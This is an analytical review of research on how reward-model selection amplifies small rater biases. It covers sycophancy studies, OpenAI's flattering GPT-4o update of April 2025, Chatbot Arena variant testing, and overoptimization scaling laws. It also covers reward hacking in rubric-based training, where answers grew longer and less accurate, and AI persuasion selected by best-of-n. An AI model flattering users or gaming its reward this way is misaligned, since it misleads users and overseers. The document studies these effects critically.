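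The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO on 20 such values. For each value they ran one version in which the judge emphasized it and one in which the judge favored its opposite. They tested the trained models on about 3,300 messages that invited inappropriate agreement. The difference between the two versions grew with training:

| Training steps | Difference in inappropriate agreement |
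|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the last step, all 20 values showed a difference in the same direction. The calculations for reinforcement learning predict this kind of growth, although the absolute change was modest. A neutral judge produced inappropriate agreement on 37.9% of the messages, and the judges that emphasized a value produced it on 39.9% on average. The researchers had also picked the 20 values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. With 20 values drawn at random, the differences went in both directions.

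### Pairs that differ in one feature

Records of natural answers can't show what would happen if an answer changed in one respect only. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made such changes deliberately. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, with 100 questions for each. For agreement, they used questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They built each pair in three steps:

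1. GPT-4o answers the question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by validating the user's view and echoing their language.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to take the feature out again.

The researchers compared the second text with the third. Both had been rewritten, so any general effect of rewriting should be similar in each. Four reward models scored both texts, and three language models judged them directly. Three people also compared each pair, and the majority choice counted. The researchers themselves did this for vagueness, where the questions required technical knowledge.

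| Feature added | Reward models gave it the higher score | Most people preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Agreement with the user | slightly less often than people | about 50% |

The language models that judged pairs directly picked the agreeable version roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaces human raters with AI judges could therefore introduce a preference for flattery that the human raters did not have.

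Across all five features, the reward models and the human majority disagreed on 39.4% of pairs. This figure measures how often their choices differed, not the size of a bias. For example, the reward models favored the version that agreed with the user slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority on 40.6% of those pairs because people and models often favored that version on different questions.

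Unreliable human verdicts account for part of the disagreement between reward models and people. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured consistency by giving a pair 1 point for a unanimous verdict and two thirds of a point for a two-to-one split. Judgments about agreement with the user averaged 74.1%. Three people tossing coins would average 75%, or slightly less if they sometimes declared a tie, so no reward model could match these verdicts reliably. Judgments about vagueness were more consistent, at 85.7%, and the reward models disagreed with them more than half the time, so those disagreements are more clearly due to errors in the models.

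Only some of these rates can be converted to score units. A reward model's rate can't be, because its scores are fixed and even a tiny bonus can decide every pair. Finding the bonus would require the average difference in score, which the researchers could have computed but did not report. The human rates can be converted after allowing for the majority vote. If each person has the same chance p of choosing the edited version, a majority of three chooses it with probability p²(3 − 2p). A majority rate of 33.7% then implies that each person chose the longer version 39% of the time, a bonus of −0.45. For jargon, the same calculation gives an individual rate of 29% and a bonus of −0.87.

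Jargon shows why regression and edited pairs can lead to opposite conclusions. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time, a bonus of 0.18. Jargon in natural answers often accompanies expertise, and the raters may have been rewarding the expertise. When GPT-4o added jargon without adding expertise, most people disliked it. A reward model trained on the natural answers could learn to reward the jargon itself.

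Regression on natural answers estimates what a reward model is likely to learn, including features that merely accompany quality. Edited pairs come closer to measuring a feature's own effect on preferences, provided the edit changes nothing else and isn't more extreme than what models normally write. It is hard to make an answer longer without changing anything else, and the padding GPT-4o adds on request may be worse than the extra text in an ordinary long answer.

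*Style Over Substance* (2025) tested answers with deliberate faults and found that those with factual errors received more favorable ratings than those that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. The ratings did not reflect a large difference in true quality.

### What effects of this size would do

Most of the positive effects that can be converted lie between 0.1 and 0.4. In the earlier pool with normally distributed quality (standard deviation 1.15 score units), a feature with an effect in this range that began in half the answers would appear in roughly 55% to 71% of winners at n = 100. At a tilt of 10, it would appear in 73% to 98% of the ideal policy's answers. Preferences of this size are therefore large enough for the argument to hold in reinforcement learning, and in best-of-n if quality has a ceiling.

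The records don't show whether either condition holds. HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena contain two answers per comparison and Community Alignment contains four, which is too few to show how close in quality the best of 100 candidates are. In a best-of-n experiment in the same paper by Sharma and colleagues, stronger selection had mixed effects on flattery.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company had decided this behavior was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

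The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considered each change beneficial when tested separately. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift toward flattery, because that feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers.

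A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the older signals together subtract 0.10 from the score of a flattering answer and user feedback adds 0.30. The net bonus for flattery is −0.02 if feedback has 20% of the total weight and +0.02 if it has 30%. At a tilt of 20, the share of flattering answers falls from 50% to 40% in the first case and rises from 50% to 60% in the second.

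Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because of the favorable results from users.

The user trial was a weak check because it relied on the same kind of judgment as the new reward signal. If training had increased flattery because users approve of it, users in a trial would probably approve of it too. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. A thumbs-up records only how one answer seemed at the time, so it can't show that constant praise has stopped being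 informative.

The episode fits the argument in several ways: developers optimized a score that included users' approval, a feature that users often like became much more common, and measures based on approval looked good. But OpenAI did not publish how much flattery affected a single thumbs-up, or the share of flattering answers before and after the update. Flattery may have had a large effect on each rating, in which case the result can be explained without the amplification of a small effect. There is also no evidence that the competing answers were nearly equal in quality.

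The changes to memory are another possible cause. OpenAI had seen cases in which memory made flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models with and without a short profile of the user placed just before the message. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, and for GPT-4o from about 28% to 46%. The profiles were synthetic and written to match the test messages, so real memories probably have less effect. Still, the result shows that a model can become more flattering without further training, and so without any new selection on ratings.

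### Testing many variants on a leaderboard

Companies also select among whole models. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million Chatbot Arena votes on 243 models and found that some developers had tested many private variants and published only the best one. Meta had tested as many as 27 in one month before releasing Llama 4. This is best-of-n selection with n = 27 and the leaderboard rating as the score.

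Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, and they disclose this. They began the study after noticing that visitors saw Cohere's model less often than larger companies' models.

Arena disputed much of the paper. It replied that its policy on private tests had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed. It also rejected the claim that private testing could raise a rating by 100 points or more, because that number came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread. It estimated that 50 tests with 3,000 votes would raise a rating by about 11 points, and that this gain would disappear as new votes came in. A simple calculation gives a similar figure: a rating has a standard error of about 6 points after 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 equally good variants would on average score 2.25 standard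 errors, or about 14 points, above their true rating.

Arena's reply is convincing about chance errors, which new votes correct, but new votes don't remove a bonus for style, because new voters reward the style too. Suppose 27 variants differ in quality with a standard deviation of 15 rating points, and in the appeal of their style with a standard deviation of 10. The highest-rated variant would lead the average by about 36 points, and about 11 of those would come from style, by the earlier formula for regressional Goodhart. Arena also wrote that any sizable gain in rating must come from substantial improvements to the model, which is true only if whatever voters prefer counts as an improvement.

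Style seems to have helped one of Meta's entries, an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which was among the models that dropped in rank when LMArena adjusted for style and tone. Meta may have ended up with that style by choosing among variants, or it may have trained the model to write expressively from the start, in which case choosing among variants added little. The drop in rank is consistent with both explanations.

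Developers can also learn voters' tastes directly. Singh and colleagues trained models on mixtures with different amounts of Chatbot Arena data. Raising the Arena share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on the ArenaHard benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human votes, so the result doesn't show how far the models would have risen on the leaderboard. The result also doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers to typical Arena prompts and how much from a style the judge favors.

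*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes from these findings that such leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. This goes further than the evidence, because Singh and colleagues studied private testing, access to data and the removal of models, and did not measure persuasiveness. Caoui's estimate that intelligence accounts for most of users' gains also counts against the conclusion.

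LMArena may already have the data for a better test. By its own count, it had hosted more than 300 pre-release tests alongside 400 public models. It could rank each developer's private variants with and without the adjustment for style. If a different variant often came first after the adjustment, style would have decided which model the developer released, except to the extent that the adjustment also removes real quality. Experts could then grade answers from both variants, without knowing which was which, to establish whether the developer had given up any real quality.

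## Experiments that select harder against a reward model

Preference records and edited pairs show how much a feature affects a single judgment. To find out how selection acts on these effects, several research groups have raised n or trained for longer, then graded the resulting answers by a standard other than the reward model's score. That standard determines what each experiment can detect.

### A large reward model in place of people

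Asking people to rate answers at dozens of selection strengths would be expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model play the part of the raters:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from an earlier OpenAI project and called it the "gold" model. Its scores counted as true quality.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
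3. The researchers trained "proxy" reward models on these comparisons, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized answers against a proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

The proxy's scores kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let a and c be constants fitted separately for each method. The gain in gold score followed these formulas:

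Best-of-n: gain = d × (a − c × d)

Reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − c × ln d)

The constant a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and c sets how strongly the proxy's errors hold it back later. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2c). With invented values of a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the peak comes at about 1,400 candidates, with a gain of 0.63 standard deviations of gold score. At n = 60,000 the gain would still be 0.58, because d grows slowly with n. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000.

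Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a small one, yet its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, so it acted only as early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

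Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. In the earlier calculations, the ideal policy and best-of-n had given nearly the same results at equal divergence. Equal KL divergence therefore does not mean equal selection strength across methods in real training.

If the reward model's errors had been normally distributed and independent of quality, the gold score would have kept rising. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that the errors had some other distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was involved.

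The design cannot detect a bias that the gold model shares with its proxies. If the gold model had learned from human raters to give flattery a bonus of 0.20, the proxies would learn the same bonus, and it would be treated as true quality in the experiment. The gold score fell because the proxies imitated the gold model imperfectly. This is good evidence that a learned score stops tracking its source under strong optimization, but it doesn't show what happens with a preference that raters really have.

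Practitioners report the same pattern in ordinary training. In a typical run, the reward keeps climbing while the model's results on separate evaluations peak and then decline, according to *Lecture 9* of the course that accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, reran the design with newer models and added a rule for the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments had not yielded. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a small chat model wrote 600 answers, which supplied up to 300,000 comparisons. Their theory assumes that gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and proves that

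gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is the smaller term, the gain depends on how far the policy has moved from the starting model. When the logarithm is smaller, the comparisons contain too little information to support a larger gain, and optimizing harder only risks fitting the proxy's errors. A curve of this general form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, with both clean and noisy labels.

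Because M appears inside a logarithm, adding data raises the limit on the gain slowly. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 21%. A developer who wants to optimize much harder without risking a decline therefore needs far more comparisons or a different source of information about quality.

### Tasks with checkable answers

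Gui and colleagues checked correctness with answer keys instead of a gold model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, wrote 256 answers to each problem in two mathematics benchmarks, the grade-school GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. Four reward models scored the same answers. When the reward models received both the question and the answer, as they normally would, there was no statistically supported fall in correctness as n rose to 256 in any of the eight combinations of benchmark and reward model.

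The researchers then changed what the reward models could see. The clearest failure came from a reward model called Tulu-3 8B, on MATH-500:

| What the reward model saw | Right answer ranked above wrong | n with highest correctness | Fall from there to n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points, not significant |
| Answer only | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points |
| Masked question and answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points, not significant |
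| Another question and answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points, not significant |

Hiding the question does not seem to explain the loss of 6 points by itself, because the masked version also hid it and showed no clear fall. Unlike the answer-only version, the masked version kept the usual layout of a user's message followed by a reply. Gui and colleagues therefore treat the unfamiliar format as a likely contributor. With a second reward model, Skywork's 4-billion-parameter model, the chosen answers kept improving up to n = 256 even without the question.

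They also analyzed public data in which four language models had written 32 answers to each prompt. The data covered five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, broad academic knowledge, instructions with checkable requirements, and short Python programs. For each of the 65 pairings of these tasks with 13 reward models, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers of the 32 were correct less often than the average answer.

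That happened in six pairs, all of them on the Python task. With three of the six reward models, any selection made the programs worse. By n = 32, correctness was lower than for a random draw by 17 points with InternLM2-7B, 16 or 17 with Starling-7B and 8 with Nemotron-340B, by far the largest model of the three. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and then fell by 6 points. The risk depended on both the model that wrote the programs and the one that scored them, and the researchers did not identify what the reward models were responding to.

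Ordinary pairwise accuracy was about as good as the specialized measure of the top answers at predicting where a smaller n would help. In these pools, a developer who had checked accuracy on the right task would usually have had some warning.

Yano and colleagues scored much larger pools of 10,000 answers each. The pools covered 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with problems from mathematics, formal proof and programming contests. To estimate accuracy at a given n, the researchers drew n answers at random from a pool, recorded whether the highest-scoring one was correct, and repeated this 1,000 times.

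A perfect selector, which returns a correct answer whenever the pool contains one, improved rapidly as n grew. Selection by the reward models improved more slowly, and in some settings it leveled off or declined. Declines were especially common with the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B. Yano and colleagues take the wider spread of scores among wrong answers, noted earlier, as a sign that reward hacking may be frequent in practice.

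Their conclusion sounds very different from that of Gui and colleagues, who call such failures rare. Pool size probably explains part of the difference, since a decline that begins at 1,000 candidates wouldn't appear in pools of 32 or 256. Gui and colleagues also averaged over all the prompts in a task, so improvement on some problems could hide decline on others. More variable scores for wrong answers do not by themselves show that accuracy has fallen at any n a developer would use. In the earlier example with unequal spreads, best-of-n still beat a random draw until n passed 3,000.

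These results count against a general claim that selecting harder on a reward model lowers true quality. On most of these tasks, with normal input and up to a few hundred candidates, selection helped or did little. The exceptions were large enough to matter, and a developer could find them by measuring how correctness changes with the number of candidates on each task.

### What correctness leaves out

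Mathematics and programming suit reward models because right and wrong answers differ greatly in true quality, and the difference is often visible, for example as a step that doesn't follow. A small bonus for a confident tone therefore lifts few wrong answers above right ones. Two pieces of advice about a job offer may differ much less in quality, or differ in ways the reward model can't detect, so the same bonus would reverse more of those rankings.

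Grading only for correctness also hides any feature that spreads among correct answers. In the earlier example where ten of 100 answers are right, a tiny bonus puts the feature in 99.4% of the winners without changing how many winners are correct. The curves in these experiments would look the same if every winning proof had opened by praising the user's question.

Benchmark problems also give the model little to flatter, because they contain no opinions and no drafts that the user is proud of. Yano and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future work. To study flattery, we need experiments whose prompts give the model something to agree with.

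### Flattery at increasing selection strength

Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an assistant that Anthropic released in 2023. Its training data included some of the HH-RLHF comparisons in which matching the user's views earned a bonus. A version of the earlier Claude 1.3 trained only for helpfulness wrote 32 answers per prompt, and the reward model chose the best of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. The researchers measured three kinds of flattery:

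- **Feedback:** whether comments on an argument became more favorable when the user claimed to like it.
- **Answers:** how much accuracy changed when the user tentatively suggested an answer.
- **Mimicry:** how often the model analyzed a famous poem under the wrong poet's name because the user had made that mistake.

Selecting harder reduced mimicry and flattery in answers. This is compatible with the bonus for agreement in the preference data, because that bonus was an estimate with other qualities held equal. In a real pool, an answer that agrees with a mistaken user is usually also less truthful, and the same data showed a preference for truthfulness. If the penalty for being wrong exceeds the bonus for agreeing, stronger selection favors answers that correct the user.

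Sharma and colleagues also built a "non-sycophantic" version of the same reward model by placing a short exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. Selecting answers with this version consistently produced less flattery than selecting with the ordinary one, so the ordinary scores still gave flattering answers some advantage, even where total flattery fell.

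Feedback flattery and mimicry rose during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2. Mimicry fell under best-of-n selection, although both methods used the same reward model. But best-of-n chose among answers from a different, older model, and training used its own mixture of prompts. Training could also change the model's behavior much more than choosing among 32 answers can. Some flattery was present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed to it.

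In a harder test, the researchers instructed the older model to agree with users who stated a common misconception, and drew 4,096 answers for each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model still selected an agreeing answer about 75% of the time. About 25% of the time, none of the answers was truthful, so even a selector that always preferred truthful answers would have ended up with an agreeing one. For roughly half of the hardest misconceptions, then, a truthful answer was available but the reward model scored an agreeing one higher.

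That figure measures the reward model's judgment in an unusual pool. Because the answering model was instructed to agree, truthful answers may have been extremely rare, and a single correction had to outscore the best of thousands of answers that agreed. Selection still reduced flattery across the whole set of misconceptions. The result is most relevant to a model that already flatters heavily, for which best-of-n would be a weak remedy.

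Shapira and colleagues tested whether the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers predict whether selection will favor agreement or correction. They used trivia questions and questions about common misconceptions, and added a cue such as a suggested wrong answer or the challenge "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that gave a correction. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

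All three reward models gave agreeing answers the higher average score on a similar share of prompts, the 30% to 40% mentioned earlier, so the larger models did not avoid the problem. The share was slightly higher for prompts that challenged the model's first answer.

The researchers then gave the same prompts to a different language model, without telling it whether to agree, and applied best-of-n. Flattery rose with n where agreement had scored higher and fell elsewhere, so the sign of the gap measured on one model's answers predicted the direction of the change in another's. But the same reward model measured the gap and chose the winners, so the test does not show where the preference for agreement came from.

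Combining all the prompts could hide this pattern. If agreement scores higher on a third of prompts and correction scores higher on the rest, total flattery may fall as n rises even though it increases on that third. Something similar could explain the mixed results from Claude 2, although Sharma and colleagues did not divide their prompts this way.

The figure of 30% to 40% is uncertain for two reasons. The instructions to agree or correct may have changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and the researchers did not control for length or warmth, so some reward models may have scored answers higher just for a more encouraging style. The prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one sample prompt asks for the model's favorite color. If the figure includes such prompts, the share for false beliefs alone could be different.

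Shapira and colleagues also compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more flattery afterwards. This fits the result from Claude 2, but one trained model isn't enough to separate the effect of the reward from other effects of the training.

### Training against a checklist

Developers increasingly score open-ended answers with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each prompt. A language model called the verifier checks which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used this method to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions. They compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked both against a panel of three leading models from 2026.

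With the weak verifier, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score leveled off. In the medical run, the share of newly earned credits that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65%. The weak verifier typically erred by giving credit for part of a requirement, for something the answer only implied, or for a loosely related statement. With the stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Repeating the weak-verifier run with more capable models of 14 and 32 billion parameters gave about the same rise.

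Results were similar on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Under the weak verifier, the trained model's score rose from 0.21 to 0.29 by step 200, then fell to 0.28 by step 450. Under the stronger verifier, it reached 0.32 and stayed close to that level.

A better verifier did not solve a second problem, which lay in the criteria. In the medical run with the stronger verifier, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. The same kind of judges, asked to compare the answers without the rubric, preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. They rated each quality from 1 to 7:

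| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics help explain the difference. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a style of formatting, held 90.2% of the weight, while those that reward avoiding errors or unwanted material held 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and contained more incorrect claims.

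Longer answers contained more claims of every kind. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence criteria contained more claims in total and more incorrect ones, but the number of criteria met had almost no correlation with the proportion of claims that were wrong. The model seems to have made more errors mostly because it wrote more. This is still worse for a patient, who has to find the sound advice in nearly three times as much text.

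These are correlations, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not change the balance of the criteria and train again to test whether the imbalance caused the longer answers. They ran each configuration only once, and the judges were all language models. They also told the judges without a rubric to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it means part of these judges' preference for the original answers came from the instructions.

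The experiment is also only loosely related to the argument about small bonuses. Presence criteria are part of the main score, and an answer that meets ten more of them gains far more than 0.20 units. The experiment does show that reinforcement learning can keep adding to a rewarded feature, and here it raised the average length well beyond what had been typical.

### How close the leading candidates were

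None of these experiments set out to measure how much the top-scoring candidates for one prompt differ in true quality, which is what the argument's second premise is about. Their curves do contain some information about it. The earlier reasoning about discarding one candidate at random works for a pool ranked by score as well as for one ranked by quality, and it gives

average quality of the winner − average quality of the runner-up = n × (average at n − average at n − 1)

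where both averages on the right are the winner's true quality. On MATH-500 with the answer-only input, correctness fell by 6 points between n = 4 and n = 256. By this formula, the top-scoring answer was on average about 1.5 percentage points less likely to be correct than the runner-up over that range.

The winner and the runner-up can differ substantially on individual problems even when their average difference is small. Suppose each is correct on 70% of problems, independently of the other. The average difference is zero, yet on 42% of problems one is right and the other wrong. The premise depends on the typical size of the difference, regardless of which answer is better, and that can't be read from a curve of averages.

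Some of the data for a more direct answer exist. With 10,000 marked answers to each problem, one could count how often the ten highest-scoring answers include both right and wrong ones. For open-ended prompts, one could use the 600 answers that Aouad and colleagues collected per prompt to measure how far apart the best few are in gold score, though the gold score is only another model's estimate of quality.

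The gold-model experiments give weak evidence that most prompts did not produce crowds of answers at a quality ceiling. If they had, the gain would have leveled off after a few draws. Instead, it grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, as it would if quality were normally distributed. In the normal pool calculated earlier, the best two of 100 candidates were 0.36 standard deviations apart, and a feature with a 55% advantage in single comparisons appeared in only 61% of winners.

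But these curves are averages over many prompts. If the answers to a third of the prompts were all equally good, those prompts would add no gain at any n, and the average curve would have the same shape but only two thirds of the height.

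## Experiments with people: persuasive and convincing text chosen from many candidates

Political scientists and AI researchers have measured persuasion directly, by showing people messages and asking what they think afterwards. Such experiments can test whether selected text sways people more, which answer keys and gold models can't. Some also measure how much more persuasive a message is when someone picks it from many candidates.

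### Small average effects

Single political messages change few votes. Kalla and Broockman (2018) pooled 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and concluded that the best estimate of the average effect on votes in general elections was zero. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) showed advertisements from the 2016 presidential race to 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The average effects were about equally small for Democrats and Republicans, and for attack and positive advertisements.

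The gain from picking the most persuasive message depends on how much the candidates' effects differ, so it can be large even when the average effect is small. Suppose two campaigns each have ten advertisements that raise support by 1 point on average. In the first campaign, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the best advertisement raises support by about 1.1 points. In the second, the standard deviation is 1 point, and the best advertisement raises support by about 2.5 points.

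### How much campaign advertisements differ

Measuring that spread takes many experiments, because chance error makes equally good advertisements look different. The company Swayable tests advertisements for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns, and its archive from the 2018 and 2020 elections covers 617 videos in 146 experiments. In each experiment, people watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service announcement, then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate. The archive includes every experiment of this kind, so campaigns could not leave out advertisements that failed.

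The table gives the average effect in points on a 100-point scale and the standard deviation of the true effects after removing chance error. The last two columns are calculated assuming that true effects are normally distributed and that testing always identifies the best advertisement.

| Races | Average effect | Spread of true effects | Best of 5 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.3 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
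| 2020, below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

*Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, by Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, corrects the 2018 spread from 1.5 points to 1.4. None of its six corrections changes a conclusion.

The differences between advertisements are tiny in absolute terms, which agrees with the 59 earlier experiments, but they are large relative to the average effect, with a spread of about half the average. A campaign that runs the best of ten advertisements instead of a typical one could therefore gain between 60% and 95% more support from the same airtime.

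Real tests are less reliable than those assumed in the table. If each estimate in the 2020 races below president had chance error with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of ten advertisements would appear to raise support by 2.9 points, but its true effect would average 1.5. Selection would still help, but less than half as much as in the table. The campaign would also overestimate its winner's effect, which is the simplest form of regressional Goodhart.

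Testing can still be worth its price. In simulations based on the archive, campaigns with media budgets of $500,000 to $5 million did best when they spent roughly 10% to 13% of the budget on testing. The simulations use an estimate that untested television advertising costs $200 per vote. They also assume, though nobody has tested this, that differences between advertisements shrink in proportion when people see them at home instead of in a survey. Hewitt and colleagues estimate that the effect in the field is about a hundredth of the effect in the survey.

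The winning advertisements had no obvious feature in common. Research assistants coded each video for tone, messenger, emotion, use of facts and other properties that theories of persuasion emphasize. Only "pushiness" was consistently associated with persuasiveness in more than one set of races. Pushier advertisements did more for candidates' favorability in both sets of 2020 races, but not for vote choice. In the corrected figures, the main properties together explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice.

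A campaign can therefore select persuasive messages without knowing what makes them persuasive, and the same may be true of a developer who selects AI answers. Counting compliments or headings in the winning answers would miss persuasive differences that nobody thought to look for.

The archive's measurements cover whole advertisements, so they don't separate the effects of content and style. They show how much variation there was to select from, but the gains in the last two columns of the table are calculated. No experiment has measured those gains by airing the winners.

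### Choosing each reply for its persuasive effect

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest direct test of selection. Nearly 77,000 British adults took part in three online studies on political issues. Most talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after. The persuasive effect is the difference in final ratings between people who talked with these models and a control group that had no political conversation.

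For some participants, the researchers added a selection step:

1. They trained a reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a conversation would move the participant's opinion.
2. At each turn, the language model wrote 12 possible replies, or 20 in the last study.
3. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

This is best-of-n applied at every turn. The results differed sharply between two groups of models:

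| Models | Effect without selection | Added by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source, given basic chat training by the researchers | 7.3 points | 2.32 points |
| Trained by their developers, such as GPT-4o and Grok-3 | 9.8 points | 0.63 points |

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the developers' models gained less because their replies varied less, which left the reward model fewer real alternatives. This explanation fits the arithmetic of selection, but the researchers did not test it by varying the spread of replies. The smaller figure also combines results from two studies. Selection added 0.80 points in the last study and had no detectable effect in the one before (−0.08). The two results are compatible, because the earlier study had less than a quarter as many participants in this comparison and a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way.

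By a rough calculation, the candidate replies at each turn differed only slightly in persuasiveness. Conversations averaged seven turns, so for the open-source models selection added about 0.33 points per turn on a 100-point scale. The best of 12 normally distributed values is on average 1.63 standard deviations above the mean. If the gains simply add up, the predictable effects of the candidate replies had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points for the open-source models and about 0.05 for the developers' models. A participant could hardly notice such differences, yet choosing the best reply at every turn made the open-source models about a third more persuasive.

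This part of the experiment supports the argument that selection can accumulate small effects that look negligible in a single comparison. But the experiment is more extreme than the argument, because its score measured only persuasion. An ordinary reward model also rewards correctness, clarity and much else. If its scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with predicted persuasive effect, and both were normally distributed, selecting on them would produce a fifth of the gain in persuasion, or less than half a point for the open-source models. The candidate pools were also unusual, because the researchers had told every model to persuade.

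The researchers also tried training instead of selection. They trained the open-source models to imitate the quarter of earlier conversations in which opinions had moved furthest beyond what the participants' backgrounds and starting views predicted. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be chance. One likely reason is that a single participant's change of mind is a very noisy measure. Many of the conversations were probably chosen because the participant was receptive, not because of anything the model wrote. A reward model fitted to tens of thousands of conversations averages out much of this noise.

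### What selection favored

The most persuasive conversations contained many factual claims. The researchers assigned each conversation one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to the participant's moral values, or presenting facts and evidence. Instructions to present facts worked best, moving opinions 27% further than a bare instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional claim that a fact-checker could verify was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion.

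Claims are content rather than style, and giving people relevant facts is often a good way to persuade them. But the number of claims explains little of what selection added. With the open-source models, the reward model's choices contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these account for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. The rest must come from other features of the selected replies, perhaps claims that were more relevant or better presented. The 0.30 figure also comes from comparing strategies that differ in other ways, so adding a claim to an otherwise identical conversation might have a different effect.

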